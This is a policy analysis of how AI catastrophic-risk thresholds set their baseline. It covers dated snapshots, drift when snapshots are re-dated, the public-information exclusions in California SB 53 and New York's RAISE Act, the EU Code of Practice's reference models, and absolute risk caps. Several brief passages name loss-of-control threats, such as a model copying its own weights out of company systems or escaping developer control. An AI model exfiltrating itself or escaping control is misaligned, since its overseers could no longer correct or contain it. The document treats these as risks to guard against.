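Some evidence suggests that 2024 is a reasonable baseline for research automation. According to Anthropic's *When AI Builds Itself*, the amount of code the company's engineers produced stayed constant from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code as well as suggesting it. By the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer was merging 8 times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since more code is not always better code. The figures also come from one company and may not describe OpenAI's researchers. But a baseline from 2025 or later would include some of the acceleration that the thresholds are supposed to detect.

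Measuring the current pace is also difficult. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an online post, uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. It estimates that Anthropic made at least half a year's normal progress in the two months before Claude Mythos Preview. Outsiders can use such an index to compare periods consistently, but the post acknowledges that one jump is not enough to tell whether the faster pace will last.

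Anthropic's own assessment relies more on judgement. According to a news report carried by Webull, the company thought in August 2026 that AI had made its research significantly faster, but less than twice as fast. It had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests were saturating, meaning they no longer registered improvements in the models. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) also reported that the company saw signs of acceleration.

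METR (2026) had already found weaknesses in this kind of evidence when it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report. It found that the company had counted one missing survey answer as a negative one, and recommended a larger sample with more detailed answer options. It also thought the report overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating it completely. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but called the report's evidence inadequate to establish this.

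### Building a snapshot that others can use

A usable snapshot needs an exact day, because a year is too vague. In January 2023 the best public chatbot ran on GPT-3.5, and by April people could use GPT-4, which was much more capable. "The best AI models as of 2023" could mean either of these, or the even newer models of that December.

A dated reference point also needs a list of what people may use. The list should specify whether they can pay for journals, consult a human expert or run specialised biology software, because each of these can raise the success rate without AI. For each AI tool, it should give the version and the features available with it, because a 2023 model inside a modern agent system is a tool that nobody had in 2023. Anthropic (2026) describes the models of 2023 as essentially chat interfaces, whereas current models can use tools and carry out long tasks.

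The next task is to save everything on the list, which is much easier at the time than afterwards. OpenAI and Anthropic named past years in their policies, so anyone rebuilding those snapshots depends on what others happened to keep. Web archives hold many old pages, but often lack paywalled papers, private forums and videos. The missing videos could matter, given how helpful the novices in Hong and colleagues' trial found YouTube. Nobody outside the search companies can reconstruct how an old search engine ranked its results, and that ranking affected which pages people could find. A poor archive lowers the baseline success rate and makes the new model's uplift look larger.

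Open-weight models are the easiest part of a snapshot to preserve. Anyone can copy the files, record a checksum to prove they have not changed, and save the software and settings needed to run them. A hosted model runs on its owner's servers, and customers never receive the weights. The owner can change the filters or hidden instructions around the model, substitute a different version under the same name, or switch the model off. Outsiders then cannot repeat a test, even if they recorded every question. If the owner keeps the weights, it can still test its own retired models, but not its rivals'.

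In 2023 the best hosted models were more capable than the open-weight ones, so a snapshot that includes only models outsiders can still run makes the baseline too weak. In the invented example, people succeed 30% of the time with the best hosted model of 2023 and 27% with the best open-weight one. If they succeed 60% of the time with a new model, its uplift is 30 points against the full snapshot but 33 against the open-weight models alone. Companies could reduce this error by giving copies of their retired models to an independent body that runs tests for all the companies, although they would have to trust it to keep the weights secure.

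Evaluators must also decide how to test the old models. Since 2023, people have learned to get more out of a model through better instructions, further training and software that lets the model check its work. Evaluators should use 2023 methods to measure what people could do in 2023, and today's methods to measure what people could do today if nobody had released a newer model. If today's methods raise success with the 2023 model from 30% to 42%, the new model's uplift falls from 30 points to 18. With a threshold of 20 points, the choice of method then determines whether the developer must add safeguards.

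The gains from better methods may be large. Anthropic's informal factor of 3 a year for improvements after training would compound to a factor of 27 over three years. An old model could not benefit from all of these improvements, because some depend on abilities that only newer models have. In 2025 Anthropic had no direct way to measure the improvements, so it tracked them by elapsed time and required a full reassessment once six months' worth had accumulated.

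Stored scores have the same weakness. OpenAI treats the result of a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because later methods may reveal more. This is a cautious way to judge a new model, but when a comparison uses an old model's score that is too low, the baseline is too low and the new model's uplift looks too high. Evaluators can correct for this only if they can run the old model again.

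Human scores are easier to keep. The Anthropic system card for Opus 4.8 compares models with a stored expert average of 0.221 on a virology test with images, on which Opus 4.8 scored 0.47. It also covers an RNA design task on which the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics has tested 57 people since 2018. Dyno has not published the sequences, so models cannot have learned the answers in training, and it grades models and people by the same rules. But people tested recently may have had better software than those tested in 2018, so a snapshot should store each person's test date, tools and time limit along with the score. It should also keep the original answers so that new graders can mark old and new work together.

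### Early and late dates

An early date counts more of AI's total effect. The invented example now has a success rate for each of three snapshots.

| Snapshot | Success with the snapshot's tools | Success with the new model | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools of 2021 | 25% | 60% | 35 points |
| Models of 2023 | 30% | 60% | 30 points |
| Models of 2025 | 50% | 60% | 10 points |

With a threshold of 20 points, the developer must add safeguards under the 2021 and 2023 snapshots but not under the 2025 one. The 2021 snapshot gives nearly the same result as a control group without AI. The 2023 snapshot leaves out the 5 points that early chatbots added. If those 5 points were already dangerous, the developer has accepted them by choosing the 2023 snapshot.

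The 2025 snapshot is the most realistic one for judging what withholding the new model would achieve, but every snapshot becomes less realistic over time. By 2030, an attacker limited to 2025 models would be as unrealistic as one limited to 2021 tools is now. Evaluators would also have more trouble reproducing the old tools and finding people who could use them well.

If the baseline date is early, new models can also eventually all exceed the threshold by a wide margin. The comparison then still shows that they all need some safeguards, but it no longer helps a developer decide which need the strongest. The developer can deal with this without changing the baseline by adding higher thresholds measured from the same date.

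### Changing the date without restoring drift

A developer may eventually want a newer snapshot because the old one has become too hard to reproduce or too far from real conditions. Updating the snapshot solves these problems, but all the risk added between the two dates becomes part of the new baseline. In the next example, each year's best model raises a novice's success rate by 10 points. The developer must add safeguards when uplift exceeds 20 points, and it moves the snapshot forward every two years, after testing that year's model.

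| Year | Success with the newest model | Uplift since year 0 | Uplift since the current snapshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | – | – |
| 1 | 35% | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 45% | 20 | 20 |
| 3 | 55% | 30 | 10 |
| 4 | 65% | 40 | 20 |
| 5 | 75% | 50 | 10 |
| 6 | 85% | 60 | 20 |

Comparison with the original snapshot triggers safeguards in year 3, but comparison with the re-dated one never does, even when novices succeed 85% of the time. In general, a re-dated threshold never triggers safeguards if the yearly rise multiplied by the years between snapshots stays at or below the limit. In that case, the dated baseline still drifts, but it moves only once every two years.

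The remedy is to carry the earlier increase forward. Before retiring the old snapshot, the developer runs a trial in which some people use the tools of year 0 and others use those of year 2. If the year 2 group scores 20 points higher, the developer adds 20 points to every later result. A model that scores 10 points above the new snapshot in year 3 then counts as 30 points above the original. Statistical agencies do something similar when they update the basket of goods in a price index, linking the old and new series so that the index still includes past inflation.

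Each link adds error. If every overlap trial has a margin of error of ±8 points and the errors are independent, the margin after four links is about ±16 points. The developer should re-date rarely and make the overlap trials large. It also has to run them while the old models still work, which is another reason to preserve hosted models before their owners retire them.

A rule for re-dating a snapshot should state in advance what justifies a change. Acceptable reasons might include the loss of a tool that evaluators cannot replace, or the arrival of a date set several years ahead. The fact that a model is about to fail the test should not count. In March 2025 Anthropic promised to reconsider its whole list of capability thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. That ensures a regular review, but the review happens just when a threshold has started to constrain the company.

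The Frontier Model Forum says periodic reviews can account for changes in the wider risk and in society's tolerance of it. If people become willing to accept more risk, the developer can raise the limit openly and defend the new figure. Moving the snapshot date has the same effect, but readers are less likely to notice.

Anthropic's recent revisions show how hard such changes can be to follow. Its board must approve each one after consulting the company's oversight trust, and the company publishes the new version with a log of changes, which are useful safeguards against a quiet rewrite. But in the log, Anthropic describes the February 2026 version as a comprehensive rewrite without mentioning the loss of the 2023 baseline. For the May version, it says only that the new threshold for novel weapons better tracks "the threat model of concern". Readers have to compare the full texts to find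 out that Anthropic removed the date and later restored it in a different place.

The May revision also changed several things at once. Anthropic called it a revision in its policy but a clarification of its original meaning in the Opus 4.8 system card. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected that the new threshold was strictly harder to reach, because a model must now replace scarce experts, whereas before it only had to help attackers significantly. He is right about the kind of help required, but the new threshold is easier to reach in another respect, because it includes weapons about as damaging as COVID-19, while the old one covered only far more damaging weapons.

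Anthropic said its earlier arguments that models had not crossed the old threshold would also work for the new one. Those arguments cover only models judged to be below the old threshold. A company that changes a snapshot could instead score several past models under both versions, including some above the threshold, and publish any result that differs. It could also change the date and the threshold in separate steps, so readers can see the effect of each. Someone with no part in the next release decision should approve the change, and safeguards that the old snapshot required should stay in place until the comparison of past models is complete.

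## How AI laws and codes fix the comparison

A company can change the baseline in its own policy shortly before a release, but it has far less control over a baseline in a statute. California and New York have written one into law for the most capable AI models by limiting what a developer may leave out when it assesses catastrophic risk. The European Union's code of practice instead lets a company compare a new model with an older one if the older one meets certain conditions.

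### California's exclusion for public information

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53) became law in September 2025. It covers frontier models, which are foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million have the most duties. They must publish and follow a safety framework, and must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk whenever they deploy a new frontier model.

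SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped the control of its developer or user.

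The definition leaves out the risk from information that a model gives its users if the public can already get that information "in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model".

The last few words of that clause fix the baseline. Suppose model A describes a step in making a weapon that no website or paper explains, and a year later another company releases model B, which describes the same step. If any public source counted, the second company could point to A and leave the step out of its assessment, and a third company could point to both. SB 53 does not allow this because A and B are foundation models, which do not count as sources under the clause.

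The clause in SB 53 works roughly like a control group without AI in an experiment, except that it sorts sources and does not measure how well people perform. It keeps AI out of the baseline but lets the rest of the baseline change over time. For example, if scientists publish the missing step in a journal, the exclusion covers that step from then on.

The California Legislature defined a foundation model as one that is trained on broad data, produces general outputs and can be used for a wide range of tasks. The law uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to determine which models it regulates, but the definition itself has no minimum size, so even a small open-weight chatbot cannot count as an outside source. A specialised program such as AlphaFold probably can, because its training data is narrow. The reference point is therefore a world without foundation models, which is close but not identical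 to a world without AI.

The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), an expert report that the legislature mentions in its findings, advised policymakers to compare AI with earlier technologies such as search engines. This advice has the same purpose as the exclusion, but search engines are a less stable reference point now that they show AI-written answers. SB 53 avoids this problem by excluding those answers as a type of source, while still allowing web pages found through a search engine to count.

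The anchor affects only what developers must assess and disclose, because SB 53 does not forbid anyone to release a dangerous model. A company could keep a competitor clause in its framework and still comply, since the law requires it to describe its safeguards but sets no minimum for them. But the company may not make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and it would struggle to defend a claim that its model poses no such risk merely because a rival's model gives out the same information. If a company materially changes its framework, for example by adding a competitor clause, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

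### Two earlier attempts

California's legislature had passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to the copy in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, 2024). Its exclusion for public information differed from the one in SB 53 in two important ways.

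The first concerned which AI models could serve as sources. SB 1047 ruled out only "covered" models and their derivatives. A model was generally covered only if training it took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. A developer could therefore have excused its model by pointing to a smaller or cheaper one, and drift could have returned as efficient models became more capable. Falling computing prices would have added to the problem. If they halved, a training run that had cost $150 million would cost $75 million, and a model from such a run would escape regulation and become an acceptable source for other developers.

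Derivatives were copies of a covered model, including modified copies. A small model trained to imitate a covered model's answers would not obviously count as a copy, so information from a covered model could have reached a permitted source within weeks.

The other difference made SB 1047 stricter, because its exclusion applied only to information that "an ordinary person" could reasonably obtain. *My takes on SB 1047*, a LessWrong page, includes the objection that a developer could still be liable for public information that ordinary people could not get. An example might be a method in an obscure thesis that only a specialist would know how to find. SB 53 has no such condition, so a developer could probably rely on the thesis if it were open to the public, even if few attackers would have found it without the model.

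New York's RAISE Act changed a great deal between its first and final versions. The first version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), banned the deployment of a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It had no exclusion for public information, but it limited a developer's responsibility for harm that another person inflicted. For example, the developer's activities had to be a substantial factor in the harm, and the harm had to be one that different safeguards or a different design could reasonably have prevented or reduced. A developer could have argued that better safeguards would have prevented nothing because the attacker would have switched to another company's model. The rules on causation could therefore have introduced a moving baseline.

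The governor signed the first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025 and, after negotiations with lawmakers, an amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaced the whole text and adopted California's exclusion word for word. The two states now define catastrophic risk in the same way, according to *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

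| Text | Status | AI models that cannot count as a source | Bans release at unreasonable risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Covered models and their derivatives | Yes |
| RAISE Act, first version | Replaced in March 2026 | No exclusion for public information | Yes |
| SB 53 | Signed in September 2025 | All foundation models | No |
| RAISE Act, amended | In effect from January 2027 | All foundation models | No |

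New York's law therefore gained a clear reference point but lost the ban on release, where a reference point would have mattered most. The maximum penalty also fell, from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. Both versions let a developer argue after a disaster that "another person, entity, or factor" was responsible. A developer assessing risk in advance cannot excuse the information its model gives out by pointing to rival models, but it could still point to them in a dispute over who caused the harm.

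### What the exclusion leaves open

If a user posts model A's description of the missing step on a public forum, the makers of model B could say that their source is the forum, which is not a foundation model. The exclusion would then apply if read literally, and the baseline would still drift, delayed only by the time it takes someone to post the text. A court could instead decide that the information still comes from model A. This reading fits the purpose of the clause better, but it requires someone to find out what wrote an anonymous page, which is often impossible.

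Lawmakers could close this gap with a cutoff date, for example by accepting only sources from before ChatGPT's release. The clause would then work partly as a dated snapshot and, like other snapshots, would make the comparison less realistic. A developer would have to count information from a 2025 textbook as a risk of its model, even though anyone could read the book. A milder rule could accept later sources only if the developer showed that people had written them.

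The phrase "substantially similar form" also needs interpretation. Suppose the steps of a procedure are scattered across twenty papers, two of which contain errors, and a model assembles a single corrected protocol. Each fact may be public, but no public source contains anything like that protocol. The exclusion probably does not cover the protocol, which is sensible, since finding and combining the pieces may be the hardest part for a novice. A developer that checked each sentence separately could conclude that the exclusion applies.

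The exclusion also applies only to information. A model can troubleshoot a novice's failing experiment or break into a computer network itself. No web page does either, so a developer can't use the exclusion to dismiss these risks. But the laws give no explicit baseline for them. A developer could argue that its hacking agent does not "materially contribute" to a disaster because equally good agents are already available. The words that bar this argument for information appear only in the exclusion, though it would be odd for lawmakers to allow it for more powerful forms of help.

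Neither state's definition specifies who must prove that a source exists. This could decide a case, because a developer can prove that a source exists with a single page, while a regulator would have to search the whole public record to prove that none does. It would be fairer to require proof from the developer, which has already made the assessment and should know what it relied on.

For now the developer makes the first judgement, and both states protect a mistaken statement that was reasonable and made in good faith. Publishing a source's name might help an attacker find it, but both laws let developers redact their documents for public safety. Developers must explain the redaction where they safely can and keep the full text for five years. A developer could therefore record its sources without publishing them, although neither law specifically requires such a record.

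### The European reference model

The European Union's AI Act places duties on developers whose models pose "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. Developers can show they meet these duties by following a voluntary code, whose safety chapter appeared in July 2025 as *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list.

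Before releasing a model, a signatory must normally assess each systemic risk, decide whether it is acceptable, and send a report to the EU's AI Office. The signatory can avoid some outside scrutiny if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a safe reference model. It compares the models separately for each risk, so a new model might qualify on the risk of biological weapons but not on the risk of cyberattacks.

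An older model must meet three conditions to serve as the reference. It must have been on the market before the safety chapter came out, or have completed the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and a report to the AI Office. The company must also know enough about the model's design, abilities and safeguards. The Code assumes it does if it built the model or has all the information needed for a full assessment, including the weights. Finally, there must be no other reasonable grounds to believe the model's risk is unacceptable.

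The new model must also meet several conditions. The company must foresee no materially different way for the harm to happen. The new model's scores on relevant, up-to-date benchmarks must be no higher than the reference model's, apart from a negligible margin of error. The company may disregard minor gains that do not materially increase the risk. It must also know of no other difference, such as weaker safeguards, that could materially increase the risk. It must leave a safety margin for uncertainty and justify the comparison in its report.

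If a model qualifies, the company does not need to have independent evaluators assess it before release, give outside researchers free access to it afterwards, or publish a summary of its report. If the model qualifies for every systemic risk the company has identified, the company can also skip the updates that its most capable models otherwise need every six months. The company must still find the model's risks acceptable and apply suitable safeguards.

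Under this comparison, a company cannot rely on a rival's unsafe model, as it could under a competitor clause. A model known to pose unacceptable risk cannot serve as a reference, and a company will rarely know enough about a rival's closed model to use it as one. The rule is closer to GAMAB, the European railway rule, and has the same weakness, since total risk can still grow with the number of models and users.

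### Whether the references can drift

A company could try to use model 1 to clear model 2, model 2 to clear model 3, and so on. If each model scored one point higher than the last on a biology benchmark and the company dismissed each gain as minor, model 11 would score ten points above model 1 even though every model had passed its comparison.

The Code does not explicitly say whether a model that a company cleared by comparison can become the next reference. A newer reference must have completed the "full" assessment, which seems to rule out a model that skipped part of it. Elsewhere, the Code describes the benefits of clearance by comparison as exemptions from, or reductions in, parts of the full assessment. A company could argue that its model completed everything the Code required of it, but excluding such models is the safer reading and fits the word "full" better.

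Even if chains are allowed, a company could not extend them indefinitely without breaking other rules. Each model must pass the company's own test of acceptable risk, which usually relies on capability thresholds. Drift would therefore reduce outside scrutiny first, while the limit on risk stayed in place. That limit offers less protection without outside scrutiny, because independent evaluators are the people most likely to notice that a company has misjudged its model's capabilities. The AI Office could prevent the problem by asking companies to compare every new model with the last one that outsiders evaluated.

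The Code also contains a kind of dated snapshot, since models that were on the market before the chapter's publication can be references without having gone through the new assessment. No later model can join this group, so it is a fixed reference point, but it includes some capable models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, released under stronger safeguards two months before the chapter, could be a reference if it met the other conditions. A later model would then have to match its safeguards as well as its benchmark scores, unless the difference made no material change to the risk.

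If new evidence shows that a reference is unsafe, the company has six months to find another one or complete the steps it skipped. The new model can stay on the market with reduced scrutiny during that time, but the company still has a general duty to keep the model's risks acceptable.

### Security beside open-weight models

The Code uses a moving baseline to decide which models need protection against theft. A model is exempt from all the security commitments if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. The reasoning is the usual one for a moving baseline, that a thief gains little from stealing weights when better ones are freely available.

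One open-weight release anywhere in the world can permanently remove the security requirements for every weaker closed model, even if the released model is unsafe and its developer has not signed the Code. As open-weight models improve, the exemption will cover models that need protection today.

The word "inferior" sets a stricter test than "similar", so a closed model that only equals the best open one is not exempt. But the Code does not explain how to compare models with different strengths. A closed model might score 60 on general tasks and 50 on virology, while an open model scores 70 on general tasks and 40 on virology. The closed model is weaker on general tasks but more useful to someone planning a biological attack. A cautious company would claim the exemption only if its model were weaker in every ability relevant to a systemic risk.

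The exemption removes protection against loss of control as well as theft, because the security commitments also cover insiders, including a model that tries to copy its own weights out of the company's computers. A better open-weight model elsewhere makes a stolen copy less valuable to a thief, but it does not make an escaped model harmless.

### The unsettled position on safety measures

Williams and colleagues conclude that companies may apparently compare their models with open ones when deciding on security, but find it "less clear" whether they may do the same for safety measures such as misuse filters. The Code's commitment on security contains an exemption, but its commitment on safety measures has no similar one. This suggests that a company cannot use a rival's weak filters to justify its own.

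The Code still leaves room for the opposite argument. It requires safety measures that keep the risks "stemming from the model" acceptable, and each company writes and justifies its own criteria for what is acceptable. It also suggests that companies study the capabilities of other models on the market. A company might conclude that little of the risk stems from its own model if an attacker could do the same harm with another. The AI Office would have to decide whether to accept such criteria. The signatories have set up a taskforce, which the AI Office chairs, to help them apply the Code consistently, and it could settle the question for all of them.

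The Code defines the risk from weapons partly as "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors", but does not specify whether to measure from the barriers that existed before AI or from those that remain after earlier models have lowered them. Under the second reading, the baseline would shift each time a new model lowered the barriers further.

The AI Act ties systemic risk to "high-impact capabilities", which it defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. As those models improve, an unchanged model could fall below the standard without becoming any safer. The Code limits this effect by requiring signatories to assess four risks in every model it covers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and large-scale manipulation. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act instead define catastrophic risk using thresholds for deaths,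 injuries and property damage that stay the same whatever other companies release.

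## An absolute cap beside the marginal test

The death tolls and damage figures in the California and New York laws define which events count as catastrophic, but they do not limit how likely such an event may become. An absolute cap does. It can work alongside a marginal test, so that a new model m has to meet two conditions before release:

- R(S + m) − R(S) ≤ d
- R(S + m) ≤ C

A new model may add no more than d to the current risk, and the total risk after its release may not exceed C. This rule combines the moving test with the cap, two of the four release tests described earlier.

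In the example of ten releases, yearly risk starts at 1%, d is 0.5 percentage points and each release adds 0.4 percentage points. The table shows the two-part rule with a cap of 3%.

| Release | Total before | Room under the cap | Total if it goes ahead | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 2.0 points | 1.4% | Allowed |
| 4 | 2.2% | 0.8 points | 2.6% | Allowed |
| 5 | 2.6% | 0.4 points | 3.0% | Allowed |
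| 6 | 3.0% | None | 3.4% | Refused |

The fifth release brings the total exactly to the cap and passes. The sixth fails, although it adds no more than the others. At each step, a developer may add d or the room left under the cap, whichever is smaller.

All ten releases would pass if there were no cap. The marginal test is also needed, because without it a single model could add 2 points and reach the cap before anyone had checked the estimates. Smaller increases give evaluators time to see what people do with each model and to correct their figures while the total is still some way below the cap.

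The cap also gives developers a reason to improve models they have already released. If the maker of an earlier model strengthens its filters and brings the total down from 3% to 2.6%, the sixth release fits under the cap. Under the moving test alone, that improvement would make no difference to the next release.

How much a cap protects depends on where it is set. A cap of 3% a year would still allow about a 26% chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years.

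### How to state a limit on risk

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, June 2024) explains how a company or regulator could state such a limit. It defines a risk threshold as a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. For example, a company might say that the chance of cybercriminals using its system to cause a certain amount of damage must not rise by more than a set number of percentage points. Capability thresholds and limits on the computing power used in training are easier to measure, but both can mislead because the harm also depends on how many people want to cause it and how well society has prepared.

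Koessler and colleagues do not propose a cap on total risk and usually prefer a marginal limit for existing dangers. Two of their recommendations still matter for the two-part rule, because d also limits an increase in risk.

One recommendation is to state the increase in percentage points rather than as a share of the existing risk, because a proportional limit allows larger increases as the existing risk grows.

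The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, found a similar problem when it compared Anthropic's first policy with British government guidance in March 2024 (Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues, *Responsible Scaling*). Anthropic had tentatively said that its fourth safety level would apply once AI became the primary source of risk in an area such as biological weapons. IAPS took this to mean that the risk from AI would have to equal the risk from everything else. If advances in biotechnology raised the non-AI risk to 10% a year, AI could add another 10% before the level applied. If better biosecurity lowered the non-AI risk, the level could apply even though AI had become no more dangerous. Studies also disagree about the size of the non-AI risk, so an unscrupulous company could choose whichever estimate suited it.

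The other recommendation, from Koessler and colleagues, is to make the baseline clear. Where AI adds to an existing danger, they say, someone must estimate the baseline risk before setting the threshold, and only then should the company estimate what its own model adds. They recommend this order because companies have strong incentives to decide afterwards that a risk was acceptable. A company that picks its baseline after seeing the figures can choose one that makes its model pass.

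### Numbers from other industries

The invented cap of 3% is far looser than the limits regulators use elsewhere. Anderson-Samways and colleagues drew on a 2016 survey of official limits for accidents that kill at least 1,000 people. The highest frequency regulators would tolerate ranged from one such event in 10,000 years to one in 10 billion years, depending on the country and industry. The frequency regulators considered "broadly acceptable" was generally a hundred times lower.

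IAPS tentatively suggested that AI companies place the threshold for their fourth safety level in the first range, and the threshold for their third level a hundred times lower. The limit would fall in proportion for larger disasters. A company that set the limit at one in 10,000 years for 1,000 deaths would set it at one in 100,000 years for 10,000 deaths and one in a million years for 100,000.

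Anthropic's tentative threshold let AI match the existing risk of a biological weapons disaster with more than 1,000 deaths. Research that IAPS cites put that risk, without any help from AI, at above 1% a year, so the threshold was at least a hundred times higher than the loosest limit in the survey.

The same figure shows why a cap has to specify which risks it covers. If a regulator capped biological risk from all sources at one event in 10,000 years, the world would have been over the cap before the first language model, and any model that added to the risk would fail. If the cap covered only the risk that AI adds, a model could add some risk and still pass. IAPS recommends an "absolute" threshold, by which it means an increase above a baseline without AI, stated in percentage points. The threshold applies to risk before safeguards and triggers stronger measures. The proposal therefore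 does not limit total risk, and ten models that each added one event in 10,000 years could together add one event in 1,000 years.

Many industrial limits also leave total risk uncapped. Koessler and colleagues cite an American aviation rule under which failures that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and land safely should not occur more than once in a billion flight hours. As with the European railway rule, the total number of failures can grow with traffic even if every plane complies. British nuclear limits also apply per plant and year. To turn such a rate into a cap, a regulator would have to tighten it as the number of planes, plants or models grew.

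SaferAI, a research organisation, has proposed something closer to a cap. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) ask developers to define a "risk tolerance", the aggregate level of risk from AI systems that society is willing to accept. They prefer to express this as probability multiplied by severity over a given period. A 1% yearly chance of $10 billion in damage and a 10% yearly chance of $1 billion would both come to $100 million a year. Where severity is hard to quantify, a developer can describe a harmful event in words and limit its probability. They give the example of a 10% yearly limit on the chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure, though the 10% is illustrative and not a recommendation. They warn that without a defined tolerance, risk can keep rising while safeguards become less adequate.

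None of these proposals establishes which number is right. Koessler and colleagues describe three ways regulators have chosen a limit. Some look at the risks people already accept, such as those of driving. Most seem to copy limits from other industries or countries. A few, notably in shipping, have weighed costs and benefits systematically. American nuclear regulators compared nuclear power with coal, its competitor in generating electricity, but AI has no obvious competitor to compare it with. All three groups of researchers would prefer a public or shared body to set the limit, since the public bears the risk.

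### What a cap needs

Whoever sets a cap has to define the harm and the area it covers. A cap for a single kind of attack should be lower than one for all kinds together, because it covers less of the danger. American regulators once had separate limits for three hazards of a rocket launch (explosive debris, toxic release and blast), each at 30 in a million. They replaced these with a combined limit of 100 in a million, which left the total allowed risk about the same. For AI, the area probably has to be the whole world, since a model released in one country can help an attacker in any other.

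The period over which to count harm is harder to choose. A year suits companies' planning, but Koessler and colleagues point out that someone may need several years to develop a biological weapon. A company that counted only the harm within a year of release would leave out much of that danger. The cap could instead limit the harm expected each year from all models available that year, including older ones.

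A cap also needs a rule for deciding which harms the models caused. The usual legal test is whether the harm would have happened without the model. When models are interchangeable, this test can excuse every maker, because another model could have been used instead. For a cap on total risk, the evaluator should ask whether the harm would have happened without any of the models.

The next requirement is an estimate of total risk across developers, which can't be found by adding up the companies' own figures. Suppose five companies each report a 1% yearly risk. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 4.9%. If all five figures describe the same few attackers, who would use whichever model was available, the total may be little more than 1%. If attackers gain by combining models, the total could be higher than 4.9%.

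An evaluator can build a joint estimate from the number of attempted attacks and the chance that each succeeds. In an invented example, 20 groups a year make a serious attempt, and each has a 0.13% chance of success with the models now available. The yearly chance of at least one success is about 2.6%. If a new model raises each group's chance to 0.15%, the total rises to about 3%, as it does with the fifth release. Real estimates divide an attack into many more steps. Researchers have modelled nine kinds of cyberattack this way, using benchmark results to judge how much AI changes each step. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes such work as being at an early stage.

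Because the estimate will be uncertain, the rule should leave a margin. One way is to compare the cap with the top of the plausible range instead of the best estimate. If the true risk could be twice the best estimate, a 3% cap allows a best estimate of at most 1.5%. In the ten-release example, the first release would pass and the second, at 1.8%, would not. If better evidence showed that the true risk could be at most 25% above the best estimate, the limit on the best estimate would rise to 2.4%, and the second and third releases would fit. Developers would therefore have a reason to pay for better evidence. The drawback of a wide margin is that it will block some releases that are safe enough.

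Estimating the total risk also requires someone who can see every developer's models, since developers know little about their rivals' systems. Koessler and colleagues add that companies have the information about capabilities and use, while governments have the intelligence about who might attack and where society is vulnerable. Neither can estimate the total alone. The body making the estimate would also need access to unreleased models, because a model used only inside a company can already be stolen or escape control. Anthropic recommends that third parties decide which developers must provide risk analyses and whether those analyses are good enough, and that countries harmonise their standards.

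Finally, the cap needs a rule for what happens when the total exceeds it. This can happen without a new release, for example if researchers publish a dangerous method or discover that an old model is more capable than they thought. While the total is above the cap, the rule should allow any release that does not increase the total, so that it doesn't block defensive models that would lower the risk.

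Refusing new releases would not be enough to bring the total back under the cap. The regulator could also require stronger safeguards on existing models, or withdraw some of them, by a fixed deadline. This would not work if open-weight models alone had taken the total over the cap. Governments could then reduce the danger through better defences, such as vaccines. If that failed, they would have to raise the cap openly or accept that they were breaching it.

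### Whether rough estimates can bind anyone

The obvious objection to a cap is that nobody can estimate total risk well enough to justify refusing a release. Koessler and colleagues largely agree, saying that risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them, and that companies should rely mainly on capability thresholds until risk estimates improve.

In the example of the 20 groups, trials might establish fairly well that a new model raises an attacker's chance of success from 0.13% to 0.15%, but the number of attempts is much harder to know. The table gives the result for three guesses at that number.

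| Serious attempts a year | Total risk before release | Total risk after release | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.65% | 0.75% | 0.1 points |
| 20 | 2.6% | 3.0% | 0.4 points |
| 80 | 9.9% | 11.3% | 1.4 points |

The total is far below the 3% cap if there are 5 attempts a year, but if there are 80, it was already more than three times the cap before the release. An evaluator has to be able to tell these cases apart to apply the cap.

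But the last column changes as well. The same release passes a marginal limit of 0.5 points if there are 20 attempts a year and fails if there are 80. A company that states its marginal risk in percentage points, as it should, therefore needs to know the number of attempts, just as the cap's evaluator does. It can avoid the problem only by reporting a ratio, which doesn't show how much danger the release adds. The marginal test keeps some advantage, though less than the objection implies. A danger that the new model doesn't affect drops out of the difference but remains in the total.

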